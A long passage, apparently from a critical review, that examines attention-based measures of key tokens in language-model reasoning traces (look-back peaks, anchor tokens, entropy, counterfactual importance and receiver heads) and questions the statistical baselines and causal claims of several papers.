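Li and colleagues also report that the model tends to be less certain at look-back peaks. They compared the average token entropy at the peaks with the average over all response tokens. The table also includes their results for separate parts of the network, for the mixed question-answering collection CrossThink-QA, and for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Setting | All response tokens | Look-back peaks | Difference |
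|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, GSM8K | 0.2386 | 0.3608 | +51% |
| Peaks from the bottom third of layers | 0.2386 | 0.3634 | +52% |
| Peaks from the middle third | 0.2386 | 0.2996 | +26% |
| Peaks from the top third | 0.2386 | 0.3300 | +38% |
| CrossThink-QA | 0.5250 | 0.7075 | +35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2404 | 0.3082 | +28% |

The comparison understates the difference between peaks and other tokens, because the average over all tokens includes the peaks. If one token in five were a peak, the other tokens in the first row would have an average entropy of 0.21, and the peaks' average would be 73 percent higher.

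The uncertainty is small in absolute terms. The average entropy at peaks is close to that of a choice between two candidates at 88 and 12 percent (about 0.37, using natural logarithms), and the average for all tokens is close to that of a choice at 94 and 6 percent (about 0.23). Most tokens in a reasoning trace have very low entropy, so the higher average at peaks may come from a minority of them where more than one continuation is plausible. The paper calls the results for Llama and question answering statistically significant but reports no test or error bars.

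The layer results are a little odd. Li and colleagues define the bottom layers as the first third of the network, next to the input, but explain the high figure for these layers by what happens "near the output". By their definition, the peaks with the most uncertain tokens come from the layers that have processed the text least. Hidden states there still mostly represent the current token, so early heads can probably recognize a "So" or a "Then" and attend further back at such words without any information about what the next step will require.

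### Hesitation, phrase openings and preparation

Li and colleagues suggest that the two quantities may be aspects of the same process. On this reading, look-back peaks occur where the nearby words leave the next token uncertain and the model attends to text further back to resolve the ambiguity.

This is hard to accept as it stands because, under the timing rule, the model has already picked token *t* when it computes the row that gives WAAD<sub>t</sub>. If looking back helped the model choose the opening word of a phrase, WAAD should rise at the last token of the previous phrase, which for "by the way" is the token before "by".

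The paper also breaks down eight example responses by position. In seven of them, which contain 304 look-back peaks in total, 33 percent of the peaks fell on the same token as an entropy peak. Another 15 percent came one token after an entropy peak, and 12 percent came one token before. Only this last group has the order that hesitation requires, because the model chooses an uncertain token in the attention row of the token before it. Li and colleagues don't report the percentages expected by chance, so even the 33 percent is difficult to judge. They also don't report the average entropy of the token right after a look-back peak, which would be a better test.

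Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later faced the same timing problem in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*. They wanted to steer a model toward safer and more helpful answers by intervening at only some tokens. They had to decide whether to intervene at token *t* before it existed, so they used WAAD from the row at *t* − 1. They compared this signal with entropy, position and random choice in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, on 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions.

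Choosing the tokens by entropy gave the best results at nearly every rate of intervention, while the gains from WAAD were less consistent. If WAAD in the earlier row closely tracked uncertainty about the next token, choosing by either signal would have given much the same tokens and about equally good results. Hu and colleagues measured answer quality on tasks unlike GSM8K, so this is only mild evidence against hesitation.

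Uncertainty doesn't generally go with broader attention either. Li, Wu and colleagues, a different group, measured how widely attention spreads in one middle layer of a Qwen3 model (*Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, 2026). Over 97,995 response tokens, the correlation between this spread and token entropy was −0.19, which accounts for less than 4 percent of the variance. They point out that an uncertain choice can depend on a few premises and a predictable one can draw on many positions. The result is compatible with the higher entropy at look-back peaks, because spread measures how widely attention is distributed, not how far back it reaches. It suggests that the link between entropy and those peaks is specific to certain places in the text and not a general response to uncertainty.

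The start of a new phrase could make the next token uncertain and also make attention reach further back, without either effect causing the other. A finished phrase can be followed in many ways, so the next token is hard to predict. Once the model has picked that token, the words just before it belong to the previous phrase, so attention goes to earlier text.

Ordinary grammar might explain part of the distance. Vig and Belinkov found that attention in GPT-2's middle layers often connects grammatically related words, which were 3.89 tokens apart on average in their Wikipedia sentences. A word that opens a clause often relates to one in an earlier clause. This explanation fits the timing, because it would put high entropy and high WAAD at the same token. It fits the layer results less well. GPT-2's attention matched grammatical relations most closely in the middle layers and poorly in the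 first ones, while the entropy difference in Qwen3-4B-Base is smallest in the middle third of the layers and largest in the bottom third.

The same observations are compatible with preparation, in which the look back at *t* gathers what the model needs for token *t* + 1 or later ones and plays no part in choosing token *t*. High entropy at *t* would then be incidental, because it would only indicate that a new step is starting, so the entropy result neither supports preparation nor counts against it. For now, phrase openings are the simpler explanation, since they account for the sawtooth and the entropy without assuming that the heads retrieve anything in particular.

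Comparing identical openings followed by different content could help separate the two explanations. In the jewel problem, the model writes "Siobhan has" before "25 - 2" and again in the final answer before "23". The number it needs is about thirty tokens back the first time and about ten the second. If the heads are preparing the next token, they should put weight on the 25 in the first case and on the 23 in the second. If they are only reacting to the opening, their weights should be much the same both times, and changing the earlier numbers should not change the weights.

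## Which tokens count as key tokens

Li and colleagues report a pattern in which an important token appears at a look-back peak or just after it. Whether look-back peaks precede key tokens depends on how researchers measure a key token. A token may receive heavy attention from later text even though a similar token would have led to the same answer, and a token that changes the answer may receive little attention afterward.

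### Four measures on one trace

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, asked a reasoning model how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first settled on 5 × 4 = 20. It then wrote a sentence that begins "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value" and proposes converting the number to decimal. It got 419,430, which lies between 2<sup>18</sup> and 2<sup>19</sup>, so it needs 19 binary digits. This is correct because the leading 6 is written as 110 in binary, not 0110.

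FAI, the first candidate for finding the key tokens in such a trace, has this formula for the token at position *s*:

$$\text{FAI}_s = \frac{1}{|T(s)|} \sum_{t \in T(s)} \bar{\alpha}^{\,\text{long}}_{t,s}$$

Here ᾱ<sup>long</sup><sub>t,s</sub> is the average weight that the long-range heads at position *t* give to position *s*, and *T*(*s*) is a window of response positions. In their analysis, Li and colleagues use a window that runs from the token itself to the end of the response.

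FAI is calculated from attention weights that the model computes only after it picks the token, so FAI can identify an anchor token only in retrospect. The same token could have a high or low FAI depending on how the text continues.

Bogdan and colleagues also average the attention from later text, but for whole sentences. They use only receiver heads, whose attention concentrates on a few earlier sentences.

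Token entropy is another candidate measure. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* calls the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy "forking tokens." Unlike the other measures, entropy can be calculated before the model writes the token.

Counterfactual importance measures how far outcomes change when the model writes something else. Bogdan and colleagues let the model finish its response 100 times with a sentence *S* in place, and 100 times from just before *S*. From the second set they keep only the responses in which the new sentence *T* differs from *S* in meaning. Then they compare the final answers *a*:

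$$I(S) = \sum_a p(a \mid T \not\approx S)\,\ln \frac{p(a \mid T \not\approx S)}{p(a \mid S)}$$

This quantity, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is 0 if both sets contain the same mix of answers and grows as the mixes move apart.

The next table shows the four measures for three tokens from a shortened version of the trace. The values are invented, and the number counts as one token.

| Token | FAI | Receiver-head attention to its sentence | Token entropy | Counterfactual importance |
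|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alternatively" | 0.004 | 0.004 | 1.05 | 0 |
| "decimal" | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| "419,430" | 0.050 | 0.003 | 0.06 | 0 |

"Alternatively" has the highest entropy because the model was equally likely to open with "Let" and somewhat less likely to open with "So". In this example, none of these openings commits the model to a method, so the answers are the same whichever one it writes.

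At "decimal", the model is equally likely to convert to decimal or to binary. Suppose it answers 19 in 90 percent of cases after "decimal" and in 40 percent after "binary", and otherwise answers 20. The counterfactual importance of "decimal" is then 0.4 ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1) = 0.75.

"419,430" has the highest FAI because the later steps keep using it. But if the model had made an addition error and written 419,424, it would still have answered 19, because every number from 262,144 to 524,287 has 19 binary digits. The sentence containing the number gets less receiver-head attention than the sentence with the plan. If that sentence has 25 tokens and the 24 others receive 0.001 each, its average is 0.003.

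In the real trace, the sentence that starts with "Alternatively" had the highest counterfactual importance. Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote at this point in other runs, all beginning with "Let me". In two of them, the model announces that it will convert the whole number, and these led to the correct answer. The other three led to a wrong one. So the choice of method probably mattered more than the opening word.

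### FAI and position in the text

A token's FAI depends partly on its position. Bogdan and colleagues describe two effects of position on their own measure, and both also apply to FAI.

The first effect favors late tokens, because attention tends to be stronger over short distances and a token near the end has only nearby tokens after it. Suppose that a position *d* tokens later always gives a token a weight of 0.1/*d*. Regardless of content, a token with 10 tokens after it then receives an average weight of 0.029, about ten times the 0.003 that a token with 200 after it receives.

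Competition works against the proximity effect, since early tokens compete with fewer others for attention. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. They leave out attention between sentences fewer than four apart, which removes part of the proximity effect, and make no further correction. In exploratory checks, they found no sign that position invalidates their results.

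Li and colleagues observe that high-FAI tokens become denser toward the final answer, and attribute this to the need to consolidate earlier reasoning. Proximity could produce the same trend, especially because their analysis counts even the closest tokens. In their training experiments, they start the window 10 tokens after the token being scored. When they started it at the token itself, training with FAI did worse than training without it.

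The word "anchor" also causes some confusion. Li, Wu and colleagues use "anchor tokens" for the 20 percent of tokens in a response whose positions have the most concentrated attention over earlier text, regardless of how much attention those tokens later receive.

### The replacement test

Li and colleagues tested whether high-FAI tokens matter by replacing them. At a chosen position, they put each of the model's most probable candidate tokens there in turn and let the model continue, always picking the most probable next token. They compared the content words of each new continuation with those of the original using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in at least one.

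Across 70 GSM8K problems, mean similarity was 0.534 after changes at high-FAI positions and 0.631 after changes at low-FAI positions. The continuation deviated more after changes at high-FAI positions in 87.14 percent of trials, which matches 61 of 70 problems. That result would be very unlikely if the two kinds of position were equally sensitive.

The paper illustrates the test with a problem about Terry, who eats two yogurts a day. Four yogurts cost $5.00, and the question is what he spends in 30 days. The model's response begins "To determine how much Terry spends on yogurt over 30 days", where the token "much" has a high FAI.

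| Change | Jaccard similarity | What the model then writes |
|---|---|---|
| "much" to "many" (high FAI) | 0.383 | Counts 60 yogurts, divides them into 15 sets of four, and answers $75 |
| "much" to "long" (high FAI) | 0.255 | Works out how long $50 of yogurt lasts, and answers 20 days |
| "spends" to "will" (low FAI) | 0.946 | Follows the original solution, and answers $75 |
| "over" to "in" (low FAI) | 1.000 | Follows the original solution, and answers $75 |

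The original solution calculates a price of $1.25 per yogurt and multiplies it by 60. After "many", the model reaches the same total by different steps. After "long", it adds a $50 budget that isn't in the problem and answers a different question.

These examples make the contrast look much sharper than it usually is. Both high-FAI changes score well below their group's average of 0.534, and both low-FAI changes score far above their group's average of 0.631. An average of 0.631 means that even changes at low-FAI positions altered, on average, more than a third of the combined content vocabulary, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of them as mostly local rephrasing.

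The examples also differ in what the replacement words mean. "How many" and "how long" introduce different questions from "how much", and grammar requires the sentence to continue differently after them, whereas "in 30 days" and "over 30 days" mean the same thing here. A reader could predict most of the difference from the words, without any attention data.

Li and colleagues base their causal claim about FAI on this test, but they don't report matching the two groups of positions by place in the text, word class or entropy. Differences in any of these could explain the result more simply.

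If high-FAI tokens cluster near the end, little text remains after them, so a single changed word lowers the similarity more. Changing one of five remaining content words gives a similarity of 4/6, or 0.67, while changing one of 60 gives 59/61, or 0.97. Word class matters because a different number or question word changes what has to follow, while a different preposition often doesn't. Entropy matters because the second candidate may be an outright error when the model is nearly certain, but the candidates may be synonyms or real alternatives when it is uncertain.

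A better version of the test would pair each high-FAI position with a low-FAI position in the same part of the response, with the same word class and similar entropy. The replacements at both positions would change the meaning equally, and the results would include whether the final answer changes as well as whether the wording does.

Even a well-matched test would show only that the token matters once the model has written it. Replacing "much" would redirect the text just as strongly if the model had picked the word at random. The replacement also doesn't test the role of attention, because a new word changes what every head can attend to. Testing whether the long-range heads are responsible would require leaving "much" in place and blocking those heads from attending to it.

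### Receiver heads and suppressed attention

Bogdan and colleagues intervened in this way on whole sentences. They selected ten problems from the MATH collection that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 48 layers, solves 25 to 75 percent of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The 20 traces average 144 sentences each.

"Thought Anchors" finds receiver heads by calculating how much attention each sentence gets from later sentences in each head, and then the kurtosis of these values. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, so a few extreme values make it large. If a head attends equally to 10 of 20 sentences and ignores the others, the kurtosis is 1. If it attends to only one of the 20, the kurtosis is about 18.

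Kurtosis doesn't depend on the overall amount of attention. A head that puts 95 percent of its weight on an attention sink in the prompt can still qualify as a receiver head because of how it distributes the other 5 percent.

Bogdan and colleagues suppressed a sentence by masking all attention to it from later tokens, in every layer and head, and measured how far the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. They compared the results with a resampling measure, in which the model writes something else in place of an earlier sentence and they calculate how much the probability of a given later sentence changes. In a problem about page numbers, for example, the plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39.

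| What they compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Kurtosis of each head on one half of the problems and on the other half | .67 |
| Attention to each sentence, between pairs of the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis | .60 |
| The same, between randomly selected heads | .45 |
| Receiver-head attention to a sentence and its resampling effect on later sentences | .22 |
| Receiver-head attention to a sentence and the effect of suppressing it | .19 |
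| Suppression and resampling effects for pairs of sentences | .20 |
| The same, for sentences fewer than five apart | .34 |

The .67 means that largely the same heads act as receiver heads on different problems. These heads also attend to many of the same sentences, but the overlap among randomly selected heads is .45, so most of it isn't specific to receiver heads. Sentence position could explain some of the overlap.

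The correlation of .22 is the most relevant to key tokens because it compares attention with an effect on the text. It was positive in 18 of the 20 traces, so it is probably real, but it accounts for only about 5 percent of the variance in the ranks. Noise in the resampling estimates lowers the correlation somewhat, but even so, receiver-head attention is a poor guide to which sentence matters.

Suppression is stronger evidence in one respect, because it interferes with attention directly. Its results correlated positively with those of resampling in 19 of the 20 traces. The correlation was higher at short range, as expected if suppression captures direct effects and resampling also includes indirect ones. In the base-16 trace, suppressing the sentence where the model first arrives at 419,430 markedly affected the later decision to check the conversion and the sentence that confirms it. But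 models are not trained with their own sentences suddenly hidden from them, and Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for some of the measured effect.

They also switched off receiver heads and compared the result with switching off the same number of other heads in the same layers. On 32 problems, the intact model was right 64.1 percent of the time. Removing 128 of its 1,920 heads made no significant difference. Removing 256 lowered accuracy to 48.8 percent for receiver heads and 52.7 percent for the others. Removing 512 lowered it to 27.7 and 37.3 percent, a statistically significant gap (*p* = .02). Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than other heads, but the difference was clear only when more than a quarter of all heads were removed. The experiment also doesn't show that the sentences receiver heads attend to are the important ones.

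Reasoning training may strengthen the pattern. When Bogdan and colleagues ran the same traces through the base model, Qwen-14B, the most attended sentences received less attention than in the reasoning model, whose top 16 heads gave them up to 1.8 times as much. They call the finding tenuous because an 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed no such difference. Receiver heads were also more common in the later layers of the Qwen model but not of the Llama model.

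### When two attention measures agree

Li and colleagues borrowed the idea of receiver heads to check their own measure. They computed FAI once from the long-range heads and once from receiver heads. They found that 60.84 percent of the receiver-head peaks fell on a long-range peak, compared with 22.41 percent expected if the receiver-head peaks were at random positions.

| Setting | Expected by chance | Observed |
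|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, GSM8K | 22.41% | 60.84% |
| Bottom third of layers | 22.58% | 46.33% |
| Middle third | 22.69% | 51.52% |
| Top third | 16.78% | 66.52% |
| Question answering | 20.27% | 64.78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.19% | 72.25% |

In the paper's eight example responses, the overlap ranged from 49 to 83 percent. Li and colleagues say the two ways of selecting heads "mutually corroborate one another". The agreement is consistent, but it only weakly confirms that either measure finds important tokens.

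Both measures average columns of the same attention matrices, so they share most biases. If commas or late tokens attract extra attention in many heads, they will produce peaks in both measures. The two groups of heads may also overlap, since a head can have both a long average distance and a high kurtosis. Li and colleagues don't report how many heads overlap.

Random positions are also too weak a comparison. In Bogdan and colleagues' model, randomly selected heads attended to fairly similar sentences. If two random groups of heads in Qwen3-4B-Base shared half of their peaks, an overlap of 61 percent would add little evidence. Li and colleagues could compute the overlap between random groups from the attention matrices they already have.

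The two measures also seem to pick out different content. Li and colleagues report that high-FAI tokens typically hold intermediate results. Bogdan and colleagues found that receiver heads attend most to sentences in which the model plans, expresses uncertainty or checks earlier work, and very little to sentences in which it calculates. Averaging over sentences could explain this, because it dilutes the attention to a single number, as in the example with 419,430. The two studies also used different models and problems. Either way, "the token that later text attends to" has no single clear meaning.

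### Uncertain tokens and real forks

High entropy is the most popular alternative to attention for identifying key tokens, mainly because it takes little compute to measure. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* measured entropy for more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. Words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose" had some of the highest average entropies. Word endings, pieces of code and parts of mathematical expressions had the lowest. Entropy is calculated separately at each position, so the same word can have low entropy in one place and high entropy in another.

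To test whether the uncertain tokens act as forks, the researchers changed the sampling temperature separately for tokens with entropy above and below 0.672. Lowering it for the high-entropy tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it for the low-entropy ones. Raising it for the high-entropy tokens worked substantially better than raising it for the low-entropy ones, because the latter could make the model write nonsense.

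This shows that randomness improves the model's output at uncertain positions and worsens it elsewhere. It doesn't show that a typical high-entropy token determines the direction of the reasoning. Low-entropy tokens also seem important, in a different sense, because the text becomes nonsense when the model gets them wrong.

Many high-entropy tokens are not forks. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a position where the model's probability is split between "company" and "company's", which mean nearly the same thing. The paper therefore uses entropy only to find candidates, then substitutes other tokens and checks whether anything changes when the model continues. Li and colleagues' replacement test is similar but uses FAI instead of entropy.

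*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared high-entropy tokens with tokens used to plan the solution. Most planning tokens were among the 30 percent with the highest entropy, but less than 10 percent of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Part of this gap comes from the different sizes of the two groups. If only 3 percent of all tokens were planning tokens, for example, they could make up at most a tenth of the top 30 percent. Still, selecting tokens by high entropy would capture most planning tokens along with many others. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (July 2026) reviewed the literature and found no consensus on whether high entropy marks real forks in the reasoning or only uncertainty.

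Entropy and FAI pick out largely different tokens in Li and colleagues' data. In their eight example responses, 77 of the 304 long-range FAI peaks (25 percent) fell on an entropy peak. Another 25 percent came one token after an entropy peak, which is consistent with an uncertain opening word followed by the content. Li and colleagues don't report how much overlap to expect by chance, and the other comparisons in these examples also lack a chance figure.

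### Steps that change the answer

Researchers can directly measure how much each step matters for the answer, but they have to decide what to compare it with. Bogdan and colleagues also tried an older method, which interrupts the model before and after a sentence and forces it to answer immediately. Sentences that calculate score highest by this measure, while those that plan or express uncertainty score highest on counterfactual importance. In the base-16 trace, the forced answers missed the importance of the sentence that proposes the decimal conversion, because right after it the model has a method but no result.

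*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) uses a different measure, called advantage, which is borrowed from reinforcement learning. A step's advantage is the probability of reaching the trace's final answer after the step, minus the probability just before it. In the invented example, the chance of answering 19 just before "decimal" is the average of 90 and 40 percent, or 65 percent. The advantage of "decimal" is therefore 90 minus 65, or 25 percentage points.

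They object to the KL measures of Bogdan and colleagues for three reasons. First, KL divergence doesn't show whether an answer became more or less likely. If "decimal" had lowered the chance of 19 from 90 to 40 percent, its counterfactual importance would still be positive, at 0.55. Second, shifts among irrelevant wrong answers can inflate the KL divergence. Third, when the model nearly always writes the same sentence, few samples with a different meaning remain, which makes the estimate unreliable. Bogdan and colleagues also mention this last problem.

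Advantage can also miss tokens that the answer depends on. If the model writes a token with probability *p*, the token's advantage cannot exceed 1 − *p*, because the probability of a correct answer just before the token already counts the cases where the model writes it. The model is almost certain to write "25" after "So, Siobhan has", so that token's advantage is close to zero, even though a wrong number would ruin the answer. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a capable model always evaluates correctly, where each step has zero advantage even though it is necessary. They don't consider this a flaw, because such a step adds nothing to what the model was already going to do.

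The bound also explains why entropy is a useful filter but a poor final measure. A token needs some uncertainty to have a large advantage, but uncertainty alone isn't enough. This makes both measures awkward for studying planning, because if a model's earlier computation had already firmly determined a token, the model would write it with near certainty and the token would rank as unimportant by both advantage and entropy.

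Du and colleagues estimated advantages by letting Qwen3 models continue 50 times from every step of their responses to math problems. If the true probability is 0.5, an estimate from 50 continuations has a standard error of 0.07, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.10. A single step can therefore appear to change the probability by 0.1 just by chance. To reduce this noise, Du and colleagues looked for lasting shifts in the series of estimates, and called a step consequential if they were at least 95 percent sure that it changed the probability by more than 0.1.

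Only about 2 percent of steps were consequential in Qwen3-1.7B without its thinking mode, and even fewer with it. The wording of a step often didn't help identify it as consequential. In one trace, the model wrote twice that its work might contain an error. The first time, its chance of reaching its final answer did not change. The second time, it found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52 to 94 percent.

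Responses to easy problems were less likely to contain any consequential step, and GSM8K, which Li and colleagues used for their attention analysis, was among the easiest collections. FAI always ranks some tokens highest, even in a response where no single step affects the answer. An anchor token in such a response may well shape the wording or the method, as "much" did in the yogurt problem, without being key to the answer.

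In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) compared several methods of ranking earlier steps by their importance for a later step. For each method, they removed the top-ranked steps, up to 20 percent of them, and recorded how far the log probability of the later step fell. The table gives the area under the resulting curve on GSM8K, where higher is better. Their own method, AttriCoT, removes steps one at a time and fits a linear model to the effects.

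| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| Masking sentences, after Bogdan and colleagues | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Setting attention to zero in one layer (better of two versions) | 107.1 | 111.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |

AttriCoT has an advantage because it learns from removing steps, and the comparison scores methods by removing steps. But this doesn't explain why the attention method did much worse than masking, which doesn't remove steps either. A more likely reason is that the attention method changes attention in only one layer and estimates the rest with a much smaller network, so it misses the effects that pass through other layers. FAI uses heads from many layers but involves no intervention, and Wei and colleagues did not include it in the comparison. Ranking the steps of the same traces by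 their average FAI and removing the top ones would show how it compares.

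## Whether look-back peaks and key tokens coincide more than chance allows

Premise 2 of the planning argument is that look-back peaks precede key tokens more often than the structure of the text alone explains. Li and colleagues use anchor tokens, where FAI peaks, as the key tokens. In each response, they compare the anchors with the look-back peaks, where WAAD peaks, and count an anchor as a match if a look-back peak falls on the same token or the one before it.

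In 70 GSM8K responses by Qwen3-4B-Base, 52.53 percent of the anchors were matches. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* compares this with the 36.87 percent expected if the same number of anchors fell at random positions. The table shows results for other settings.

| Setting | Shuffled anchors | Observed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, GSM8K | 36.87% | 52.53% | 15.7 |
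| Bottom third of layers | 40.25% | 54.95% | 14.7 |
| Middle third | 41.08% | 51.69% | 10.6 |
| Top third | 35.56% | 56.88% | 21.3 |
| Question answering | 36.87% | 48.99% | 12.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.00% | 40.22% | 10.2 |

In the first result, about 53 of every 100 anchors match, compared with 37 expected by chance, based on shuffling. The paper reports this as a lift of 42.47 percent, which is the difference divided by the chance figure.

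The question-answering baseline may be the GSM8K figure copied by mistake, since the two are equal to two decimal places. The baseline depends on how many tokens are look-back peaks, and two such different kinds of text are unlikely to agree that closely. In the comparison with receiver heads, their baselines differ. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller lift in question answering to the scattered facts that such answers draw on, but if the true baseline were 32 percent, the observed rate would exceed it by 17 points, more than on GSM8K.

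### Where the 37 percent comes from

A randomly placed anchor matches if a look-back peak falls on either of two positions. Let *p* be the share of tokens that are look-back peaks. If a peak has to be higher than both of its neighbors, two peaks can never be adjacent, and the chance of a match is 2*p*. A baseline of 36.87 percent then implies that 18.4 percent of tokens are look-back peaks. If peaks can be adjacent and fall independently of one another, the chance is

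$$1 - (1-p)^2$$

and *p* comes out at 20.5 percent. Either way, nearly one token in five is a look-back peak, which is why chance alone produces so many matches.

Researchers in other fields use the same kind of statistic. *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (2015) develops it to study whether floods trigger epidemics. *Does Terrorism Trigger Online Hate Speech?* (2020) distinguishes two rates. In the flood example, the precursor rate is the share of epidemics with a flood shortly before them, and the trigger rate is the share of floods with an epidemic shortly after them. Li and colleagues report only a precursor rate, the share of anchors with a look-back peak. Using look-back peaks to predict anchors also requires the trigger rate, the share of peaks with an anchor shortly after them.

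Sampling error cannot explain the main result. The paper breaks down eight example responses, which have 38 anchors each on average, so 70 responses would have about 2,660. If the anchors were independent, the shuffled figure would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3687 \times 0.6313}{2660}} \approx 0.009$$

or 0.9 percentage points. The observed difference is about 17 times as large.

Anchors in the same response may not be independent, because they share a problem and a style of solution. As a rough check, the share of matching anchors in the eight examples ranges from 48 to 73 percent, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points. This gives a standard error of 0.9 points for the average of 70 responses, so grouping by response seems to make little difference. Llama's smaller difference would also be more than ten standard errors if its responses contain a similar number of anchors.

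The data are clearly inconsistent with uniform shuffling. But *CoinCalc* (2016), which describes software for event coincidence analysis, gives the null hypothesis behind such tests as two independent series of randomly distributed events. Text doesn't fit that assumption, because commas, numbers and the openings of phrases do not fall at random. If both kinds of peak tend to occur in some of the same places, they will coincide without any closer connection.

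### Matches without a link

Suppose a response has 100 tokens, and 10 of them open a phrase. Look-back peaks fall on 80 percent of these openers and 10 percent of the other tokens. Anchors fall on 60 percent of the openers and 10 percent of the other tokens. Among the openers, a token with a look-back peak is no more likely to be an anchor than a token without one, and the same is true among the other tokens.

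| | Phrase openers | Other tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Look-back peaks | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Anchors | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Anchors expected on a look-back peak | 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 | 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 | 5.7 |

On average, 5.7 of the 15 anchors (38 percent) coincide with a look-back peak. Uniform shuffling gives 17 percent, because 17 of the 100 tokens are look-back peaks. This 21-point difference is larger than any in the paper except the one for the top third of layers, and it arises entirely because both kinds of peak tend to fall on phrase openers.

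Neuroscientists have long faced this problem when testing whether two spike trains (the lists of times at which each neuron fires) are coordinated to within a few milliseconds. Both neurons may fire faster whenever an animal sees something, which produces many near-simultaneous spikes without any precise coordination. *Closed Form Jitter Analysis of Neuronal Spike Trains* (Jeck and Niebur, 2015) points out that a test of independence then rejects the null hypothesis but gives no information about why it fails. The paper recommends a null hypothesis that includes the shared changes in firing rate. For reasoning traces, the equivalent null hypothesis would include phrase structure.

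### Before, at or after the anchor

For the eight example responses, Li and colleagues also report how many anchors have a look-back peak one token earlier, at the same token or one token later.

| Response | Anchors | Look-back peak one token earlier | At the same token | One token later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 38 | 8 | 16 | 3 |
| 3 | 42 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | 30 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
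| 5 | 32 | 7 | 11 | 5 |
| 6 | 41 | 15 | 13 | 3 |
| 7 | 45 | 15 | 18 | 2 |
| 8 | 49 | 17 | 15 | 4 |
| Total | 304 | 92 | 103 | 29 |

Under the timing rule, the 103 peaks at the same token as the anchor came too late to help pick it. Only the 92 earlier peaks could have helped, and they correspond to 30 percent of the anchors.

That leaves much less evidence for preparation. If the matches in the full sample divide in the same proportion as in these examples, about 25 percent of all anchors have a look-back peak one token earlier. With only one eligible position, the chance level is *p*, between 18 and 21 percent. The difference between the observed rate and chance then shrinks from 16 points to between 4 and 6, before any correction for phrase structure.

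The eight examples aren't quite typical. If no anchor is counted twice, 64 percent of their anchors (195 of 304) have a look-back peak at the same token or one earlier, compared with 52.53 percent in the full sample. The examples may have more look-back peaks. Excluding the second example, they contain 304 peaks and 266 anchors, whereas anchors are more common than peaks in the full sample. Anchors make up 22.41 percent of tokens there, which is the chance level that Li and colleagues give for the overlap with receiver heads. If anchors are equally common in the examples, about 26 percent of the tokens there are look-back peaks, and chance alone would put a peak just before 78 of the 304 anchors in all eight examples. The observed 92 would then be less than two standard deviations above chance. If only 18.4 percent of the tokens are look-back peaks, the number expected by chance is 56, and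 92 is far above it. The paper reports neither the lengths of these responses nor its rule for identifying peaks, so readers cannot tell which percentage is closer.

By the same counts, at most 171 of the 304 look-back peaks in the seven responses have an anchor at the same token or the next one, which is the range the claim covers. At least 133 of the peaks, about 44 percent, therefore have no anchor in that range.

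The order of the two kinds of peak is more consistent. In all eight responses, more anchors have a look-back peak one token earlier than one token later. If both orders were equally likely, the probability of all eight responses showing the same order would be 2 × (1/2)<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.008. This sign test treats each response as a single observation, so it does not require the anchors within a response to be independent.

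*Measures of spike train synchrony and directionality* (2020) describes a neuroscience test for whether one neuron consistently fires before another. The test keeps all the coincidences but randomizes which of the two spikes came first, then recalculates the measure of leading and following. If the original value exceeds those from 19 such randomized data sets, it is significant at the 5 percent level. For the anchors, this amounts to tossing a coin for each of the 121 look-back peaks that are one token away, to decide whether it falls before or after the anchor. Coin tosses would put about 60 peaks before it, with a standard deviation of 5.5. The actual count is 92, almost six standard deviations above that.

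### How grammar can produce the same order

English often puts a small word before a content word, as in "the price", "of 40" or "So, Aaron". If look-back peaks mark the small word and anchors tend to be content words, the peaks will usually come before the anchors. In the following example, phrases are five tokens long, the rates are invented, and look-back peaks and anchors are independent at each position in the phrase.

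| Place in the phrase | Chance of a look-back peak | Share of all anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | 3% | 35% |
| 3 | 3% | 10% |
| 4 | 3% | 7% |
| 5 | 3% | 8% |

An anchor at place 2 has an 80 percent chance of a look-back peak one token earlier, and any other anchor has a 3 percent chance. The expected share of anchors with a peak just before them is therefore

$$0.35 \times 0.80 + 0.65 \times 0.03 = 0.30$$

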